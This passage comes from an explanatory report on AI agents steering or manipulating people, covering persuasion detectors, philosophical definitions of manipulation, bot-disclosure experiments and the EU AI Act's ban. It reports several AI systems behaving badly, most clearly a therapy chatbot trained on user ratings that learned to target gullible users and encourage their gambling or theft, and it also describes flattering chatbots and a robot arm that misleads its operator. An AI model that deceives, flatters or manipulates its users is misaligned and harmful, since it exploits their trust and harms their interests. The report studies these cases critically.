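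The researchers then used GPT-4o to score every conversation with prompts from earlier detection methods. Eight of the nine scores had correlations with the size of the belief change between −0.05 and 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the chatbot was, had a correlation of 0.137, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in belief change. Shen and colleagues point out that the detectors may work well for their intended purpose, because spotting a tactic is a different task from predicting whether it works.

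Some of the mismatch may come from the measurements. People rarely put a slider in the same place twice, and no detector could predict that part of the change. The labels are also uncertain: when two trained people rated the same 17 conversations for manipulation on a five-point scale, their ratings matched only 35% of the time.

When the researchers used language models to predict each person's final rating directly, the predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46. But the models were given the starting rating, and someone who starts at 95 has much more room to fall than to rise. A model could therefore predict some of the change from the starting rating alone. The models' typical errors, 20 to 22 points, were about as large as the spread in the actual changes.

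*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch from a much larger project. Its nine studies tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. How often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether it changed what people believed or did. In the 28-day trial, the chatbot behaviour most closely linked to choosing a chatbot at the end was validating people's feelings, which a detector is unlikely to flag.

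### What it would take to follow people for longer

In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) compare three ways to study such changes. Randomized trials can show what caused a change, but they usually last only weeks and lose participants, and people may behave differently because they know researchers are reading their conversations. Records of ordinary use are more realistic and can cover years, but they can't establish causes, much as a recommender's logs can't easily separate what users liked from what they were shown. Simulated users can safely be exposed to harmful chatbots, but they become less realistic over long periods. Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining the three.

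They also argue that software has to keep track of time. Ten mentions of dark thoughts in one conversation may be curiosity, while one mention a week for ten weeks may signal serious trouble. A system that checks each conversation separately would detect nothing unusual in the second case.

Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, use "drift" to mean a gradual, often unnoticed move away from a baseline, towards a state the person would not usually have reached alone. They stress that drift isn't harmful in itself, since learning can look the same. They propose recording what people do as well as what they believe, because people may not notice drift. These records would include how people search for information, when they stop and whether they check what a chatbot has told them.

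A record of whom people call or visit when something goes wrong would be the equivalent measure for the choice of whom to confide in. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they have only stated preferences. Their last survey also came at the end of the 28 days, so it can't show what people would have chosen after a month without the daily conversations. A longer trial would need to keep surveying people, including those who dropped out, after the conversations ended.

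It would also need a baseline group of people who don't confide in chatbots, and they are becoming harder to find. Before the 28-day trial began, almost half of its participants used ChatGPT at least a few times a week. A third of Kirk and colleagues' sample, which was chosen to match the UK adult population, had turned to AI for company or emotional support in the previous year.

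## When steering a collaborator becomes illegitimate

Many of the agents in this report pushed their partners towards a target, though nobody set out to make the people in Shi and colleagues' trial prefer chatbots. Measuring how much a partner changed doesn't settle whether the agent should have pushed. Tian and colleagues' robot arm gave its operators misleading evidence, which most people would probably accept because the operators came to control the arm better, but few would accept a chatbot telling a gambler to keep playing. Philosophers usually discuss such differences in terms of manipulation, which they define in several incompatible ways.

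### Influence that stays hidden

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. Persuasion offers a person reasons to weigh, and coercion leaves them only one sensible option, but in both cases they normally know what is happening. Ways to manipulate someone include lying to them and playing on their emotions without their noticing.

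On this account, hiding matters because people are always under some influence and can usually allow for it. A shopper who knows why the supermarket keeps the milk at the back can still decide whether to buy biscuits on the way. Applying the definition to nudges, Susser and colleagues say that a nutrition label is not manipulative, because it prompts people to stop and think. Putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is manipulative, because it relies on a bias people don't notice at the time. They add that a manipulative nudge may still be justified if it does enough good.

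Some manipulation is easy to notice, which is a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) gives nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips as examples. Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the manipulator usually tried to hide the tactic and failed. That may be true of many guilt trips, but a teenager who nags for a new phone isn't hiding anything. Other philosophers say that only the intention has to be hidden, but the teenager's intention is obvious too.

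The description "hidden intention" fits some artificial agents well. In Hong and colleagues' kitchen, the player could see the agent standing in front of the onions but not its goal. Still, hiding may matter less than it seems. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so a claim that a technology reduces autonomy needs evidence beyond the manipulation itself. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, but one that can backfire.

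### Influence that damages reasoning

Other accounts define manipulation by what it does to a person's thinking. The simplest is that manipulation bypasses reason, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. Taken literally, this excludes almost everything people call manipulation, since even the victim of a guilt trip thinks about what to do. Widening the definition to any non-rational influence includes far too much, such as graphic pictures of what smoking does and dressing up for a job interview.

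*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) begins with how often people manipulate friends and relatives whom they would never rob or assault. Noggle defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them, a definition the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it settles on something that matters less to the choice. Iago, for example, manipulates Othello in most of these ways.

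Philosophers disagree about the standard for judging whether influence is manipulative. Some say it depends on what the influencer believes, so someone who sincerely passes on bad advice isn't manipulating anyone. Others use an objective standard. This matters for a robot like Tian and colleagues', which steers its operator towards whatever its designers set as the truth. If the designers had made an honest mistake, the robot would be manipulating its operator only by the objective standard.

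Nagging is also hard to explain this way, because it needn't give anyone a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. In his later "Mistake Account" (2025), Noggle says that such pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake. The gambler who wants to stop but gives in after enough encouragement would be an example. It is less clear whether all manipulative pressure works this way.

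El-Sayed and Brown (2024) make a similar distinction for generative AI. They call a system rationally persuasive if it relies on relevant facts, sound reasoning or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulative if it exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information. This distinction is easiest to apply to systems that talk, because a robot that moves a plate offers no argument to evaluate.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

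In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe four dimensions that a definition of manipulation could include and ask how to measure them, but they don't settle on one definition.

"Incentive" here means the influence incentive that Krueger and colleagues described. Designers can look for one by drawing a causal diagram. If a path runs from the agent's action through the person's state to the agent's reward, the agent can gain by changing that state. For example, a post may change a user's interests, which then lead to later clicks. An untrained system acting at random could in principle manipulate someone without any incentive, though this is extremely unlikely.

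Intent separates a system that reliably acts on its incentive from one that does so by accident. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, which needn't involve consciousness. One way to test for this, they suggest, is to change how the world responds to the system and see whether its policy adapts. Researchers could retrain the cooking agent with partners who go for the onions whatever it does. If it no longer learned to block its partners, that would suggest it had blocked the earlier ones to influence their plans.

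Covertness comes in degrees. A person may not know how a system decides, how its developers trained it, or that it is operating at all, and it isn't obvious which of these matters. Asking people whether a system has changed them is unreliable, because they tend to agree with the suggestion. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when people are aware of the influence, the system is persuading them if they meaningfully agree to it and coercing them if they don't. This distinction seems too simple, because the nagging teenager neither persuades nor coerces.

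Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition of harm by which an action harms someone if they would have been better off overall without it. This requires a baseline, which raises the same difficulties as it did for the recommender penalty. Some researchers avoid the problem by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that a system that orders maths exercises has an incentive to change what students believe and would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive. People can also ask to be influenced, for example by telling a recommender to get them to learn more mathematics.

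An AI agent can steer people without having a mind, but many accounts of manipulation seem to require one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an algorithm that tries out versions of a website and keeps whichever ones hold people's attention. One could say that manipulation never needs intent, or that the algorithm manipulates only in a loose sense. The philosopher Michael Klenk more usefully suggests that manipulators don't care whether their method shows people any reason to do what the manipulator wants. A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings fits this description well, since the ratings don't record why users approved. A related answer is to blame designers who took too little care to prevent manipulation.

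### Five questions to ask about a case

These accounts differ on the word, but they depend on many of the same facts: whether the partner could know about the steering, whether they can refuse or undo it, whether it works through their reasons, whose goal it serves, and whether they would endorse it both beforehand and afterwards. Each of these questions has awkward cases.

A partner doesn't need to know about every move. A tutor can pick an exercise without explaining why, and a footballer can feint. A more revealing test is whether the steering would still work if the partner knew about it. The vibrations that Kamboj and colleagues used to suggest a finger movement would still work, while the exaggerated drift would work much less well. A feint also fails once the defender expects it, but both players have agreed to a game that allows feints. So steering that depends on the partner's ignorance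 isn't always wrong, but it does need some agreement in advance.

Being able to refuse an AI's suggestions can offer little protection if people don't notice its influence. People using the biased autocomplete tool could reject its words, but most didn't think it was influencing them, so they couldn't refuse the influence. Requiring that all influence be reversible would be too strict, since nobody can unlearn fractions and that doesn't make teaching them wrong. But a student should be able to end the arrangement by stopping the lessons or changing tutors.

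Even when a car can't avoid affecting other drivers, the particular way it affects them still has to be justified. Sagheb and colleagues argued that robots will inevitably influence people, so designers might as well plan for it, and defenders of nudges say much the same. The Stanford entry responds with the example of a man on a crowded train, where everyone is bound to bump into everyone else. He uses the crush to push a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse this push.

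The requirement that steering work through a person's reasons doesn't fit physical skills well, because nobody learns to guide a robot arm by argument. Photographs of diseased lungs aren't arguments either, though they can make a real danger vivid. The philosopher Jason Hanna suggests that non-rational influence is manipulative, at least in some cases, when it makes a person's deliberation worse. By that standard, the photographs and most practice drills are acceptable, but some true statements are manipulative. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about real recent crashes.

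Knowing whose goal the steering serves helps us decide how strictly to apply the other questions. When the agent gains from a change that its partner doesn't clearly want, there is less reason to trust it with influence that is hidden or hard to refuse. But this is a poor test of legitimacy by itself. A bookseller who earns money by recommending a book you then love has done nothing wrong, while a relative may wrong you by lying to you for your own good.

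The remaining test is whether the person endorses the influence. Bob's later approval was a product of the influence, and the music student couldn't yet judge what she would gain. Like Pettigrew, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people both before and after the influence. A platform could ask users how long they want to spend on it next month, try to respect their answers, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that platforms have a conflict of interest here, and that respecting some wishes might be unethical.

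Asking about the method as well as the result helps with the novice. A beginner can't judge an understanding they don't have, but they can agree to a month of hard exercises with a tutor who won't give answers, provided they can stop. Bob's case is harder. One could tell him how the agent had changed him and give him time away from the content before asking again. If he still approved, his approval would count for more but wouldn't settle the matter, since some influence lasts.

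### How the cases compare

The table applies the questions to eight cases. Most of the answers are judgements, and several would change with small changes to the design.

| Case | Could the partner know? | Can they refuse or undo it? | Does it work through their reasons? | Whose goal does it serve? | Would they endorse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate offered | They see the plate but not the plan | Yes, by ignoring it | Yes, they have a use for a plate | The team's | Probably, before and after |
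| Onions blocked | They see the agent but not the plan | Only by waiting or going round | No, it removes an option | The team's, as the scoring defines it | Perhaps, if they learn about the tomato bonus |
| Drift exaggerated | Not without weakening the effect | Not easily during the lesson | Partly, since misleading evidence leads to a true belief | The operator's | Probably, if someone asked first |
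| Goal moved | Not from the robot | By pushing back, until the goal changes | No, they never learn why | The designers' idea of the operator's | Afterwards yes, beforehand doubtful |
| Unpredictable car | They notice it but can't tell its purpose | Not while they share the road | No, it keeps them unsure | The car's | Unlikely |
| Tutor withholds an answer | Yes | Usually, by leaving or looking elsewhere | Yes | The student's, if they want to learn | Often, though perhaps not at the time |
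| Recommender trained on engagement | Rarely | They can leave, but new tastes may stay | Mostly through exposure | The platform's | Perhaps afterwards, which proves little |
| Flattering chatbot | Seldom | Yes, though many prefer to stay | No, its agreement is poor evidence | Whatever its training rewards | Yes at the time, doubtful once they know |

The agents that offer the plate and block the onions are similar and play for the same team score, so neither their goal nor their training explains why blocking seems worse. Blocking takes away an option, whereas the plate adds one that the partner can ignore, so blocking is closer to coercion than to manipulation. Some philosophers would reserve "manipulation" for influence on the mind and exclude both cases, because the agent only rearranges the kitchen.

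The Stanford entry shows why that distinction is hard to maintain. In an example from the philosopher Joel Rudinow, a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward convinces a police officer that he is suicidal. The psychiatrist isn't fooled but has to admit him because hospital rules require it when an officer asks. The man changed the officer's beliefs but only the psychiatrist's situation, yet it seems right to say he manipulated both. If so, an agent can manipulate a cook without changing any of the cook's beliefs.

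The two robot-arm cases fail for different reasons and need different fixes. Someone could tell operators at the start that the arm will sometimes exaggerate its faults during training. They might learn a little more slowly, but they would have agreed to the method, much as patients in a drug trial agree not to know who gets the placebo. Advance notice helps less with the moved goal. It would be better to tell the operator that the tray is full and let them choose what to do.

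The unpredictable car is the least legitimate case because it keeps other drivers in doubt, against their interest and without their agreement. Cooper and colleagues' car also pressured people, by blocking the bridge when they had cheated, but it followed a rule they could learn and defended a right of way that applied to both sides. People can dispute whether such open pressure is fair, and they can avoid it by changing what they do.

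The tutor looks like the most legitimate case, as long as the student can stop using it. A school that requires pupils to use it needs the same justification as for any other compulsory lesson. The case is different for an adult who only wants an answer, because a tool designed to teach them anyway follows its designers' idea of what they need.

### Whether a shared goal is enough

The cooking agent and its partner succeed or fail together, and the robot arm in the tray example shares its operator's goal of making the object fit. But a shared goal does not by itself make steering legitimate.

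The philosopher Massimo Renzo disagrees. According to the Stanford entry, he holds that someone who manipulates you into reaching your own goal still imposes on you the end of reaching it, without leaving you free to decide whether or how to pursue it. Suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend plays on her feelings to stop her. Most people would think the friend did the right thing. Many would also think it would have been better to find another way, which suggests that the method was still wrong in some respect, even though the shared goal outweighed that wrong.

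Goals that look shared are also often only partly shared. Hong and colleagues' players had a common score, but one of them might have cared more about working out the kitchen alone, or just liked carrying onions, which the score didn't measure. Patricia Greenspan, another philosopher in the Stanford entry, suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of the relationship, and those terms differ between teammates, teachers and salespeople. A teammate can grab the pan from you in a rush without violating them, but spending the evening arranging things so that you never reach the onions probably does violate them, even if the team wins.

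A shared goal changes what the agent can gain by hiding things. If both players want points and only one knows that tomatoes are worth double, the quickest solution is for that player to say so. The cooking agent couldn't, because the game has no messages, which makes its silent steering more excusable than the same behaviour would be in an assistant that can talk. Hidden steering towards a goal that really is shared therefore needs the excuse that telling the partner would make things worse for both, which is sometimes true.

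### When disclosure costs cooperation

The best-known evidence is from *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019). People played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with either a person or a bot, and were told, truthfully or not, which it was. The bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but only when their partners thought the bots were human. Playing many rounds with a cooperative bot didn't remove people's bias against bots.

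Later experiments with different designs had mostly similar results. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments with several economic games. People expected an AI partner to cooperate as much as a human would, so distrust doesn't explain why they returned its cooperation less and exploited it more. However, in a 2025 study by Karpus and others, people in the United States cooperated less with artificial agents than with humans, while people in Japan treated the two about equally.

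These results show that both sides can end up worse off when a bot discloses that it is a bot, which is sometimes taken as a case for letting bots pass as human. But if people stop cooperating once they learn what their partner is, they hadn't knowingly agreed to cooperate with a bot. The experiments also tested only the effect of revealing that the partner is a bot. A cooking agent could admit to being a program and still conceal why it was standing in front of the onions, and the studies provide little evidence about what would be lost if it revealed its purpose.

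Disclosure can also do too little. Warning people about a biased writing assistant did not stop it from shifting their views. A general warning may be too vague to act on, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tests a more specific one, an interface that exposes a chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation. The researchers measure its success by how far people's beliefs move, which is sensible because detectors of tactics had predicted belief change badly. But a smaller shift would not by itself show that people were reasoning better.

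Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems so that people know they are interacting with an AI, and EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that authorities began enforcing new transparency rules on 2 August 2026. Legislators have accepted any resulting loss of cooperation between people and AI. But people who know they are talking to a chatbot still don't know what its training rewarded, which is usually what matters for steering.

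### What the EU prohibits

The AI Act deals with manipulation more directly in Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since 2 February 2025. It bans AI systems only if they meet four conditions, which the European Commission lists in its guidelines:

- Someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
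- The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

There has to be a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm. Companies that break the rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Partly because the penalties are severe, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the prohibition narrowly.

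The European Commission concludes that "purposefully" doesn't require a human to intend the manipulation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* had similarly proposed reading the word in terms of a system's own planning, using Carroll and colleagues' notion of intent. The Commission cites Carroll and colleagues to show that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, and adds that such techniques can also game reinforcement learning from human feedback. Incidental manipulation doesn't count, as long as the provider has taken suitable precautions against harms that are reasonably likely. The rule also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist, so it is broader than Susser and colleagues' definition.

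The requirement of significant harm excludes most cases. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and whether it is significant depends on factors such as how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether it can be reversed. According to the guidelines, psychological harm can build up slowly. One of their examples is a companionship app that makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, with risks that include suicide. Another is a wellbeing chatbot that exploits users' weaknesses and pushes some of them to exercise without rest or water. The ban would apply to the chatbot even if its provider only wanted to make people healthier.

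The law firm Arthur Cox lists systems that the guidelines consider unlikely to cause significant harm. They include companions designed to be more engaging without manipulative or deceptive practices, and systems that use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The smoking example would fail the test of whether the partner could know, but the law permits it because significant harm is unlikely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the threshold is high and partly subjective. It adds that other laws cover some of the same ground, such as the EU Digital Services Act's ban on online platforms designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users.

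The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices are not binding and leave authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice of the European Union (*Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). They were published on 4 February 2025 and have been available in all the EU's official languages since 29 July 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. Legislators have since extended Article 5. New provisions against AI-generated sexual images of people who haven't consented, and against child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

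If the agents in the table were sold in the EU, the cooking agent, the tutor and the arm that exaggerates its drift would all be allowed, since none is likely to cause significant harm. The arm that moves its operator's goal would probably be allowed too, unless the wrong goal led to an injury. The unpredictable car is a less certain case, because it impairs drivers' ability to make informed decisions and a crash is a significant harm. But its maker could point to the simulator results, where it had no more collisions than the more predictable cars.

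The therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained is the clearest candidate for a ban. It learned to pick out gullible users and encourage their gambling or theft, and its developers could have known from published research that training on user ratings can produce this behavior. Article 5(1)(b) separately protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. It does not cover people for being gullible or fond of a chatbot, so most of those users would have to rely on the general ban. A chatbot that only flatters people and leaves them a little less satisfied with their friends would fall well short of the general ban's threshold.

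The ban's wording fits poorly with a recommender that gradually changes what people like. The ban protects people's ability to make an informed decision, and someone whose tastes have changed may still be well informed about what they are choosing. A regulator would need to show that the person would have decided differently without the recommender, and researchers have struggled to estimate that kind of baseline. The wording fits the homework assistant even less well, because although the assistant may leave students less able to work alone, it does so by giving them the answers they asked for.

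### What AI companies tell their models

Companies set their own rules in the space between what the law forbids and what people would endorse. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, names human agency as one of five values, alongside faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, meaning that models should serve what people value, within limits set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people value.

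An earlier version, from February 2025, was more specific about influence. It told the assistant never to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation or by leaving out relevant facts. Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026) uses something close to the first of the five questions. It says Claude should treat any influence it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has probably gone wrong.

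Rules like these are easier to apply to a single reply than to a slight tendency that training produces across millions of conversations, because each reply may contain only what a model would readily disclose. Relying on instructions also raises Alice's problem again. Her earlier and later instructions about fast food were both clear, but an assistant that respects her agency still has to decide which to follow.
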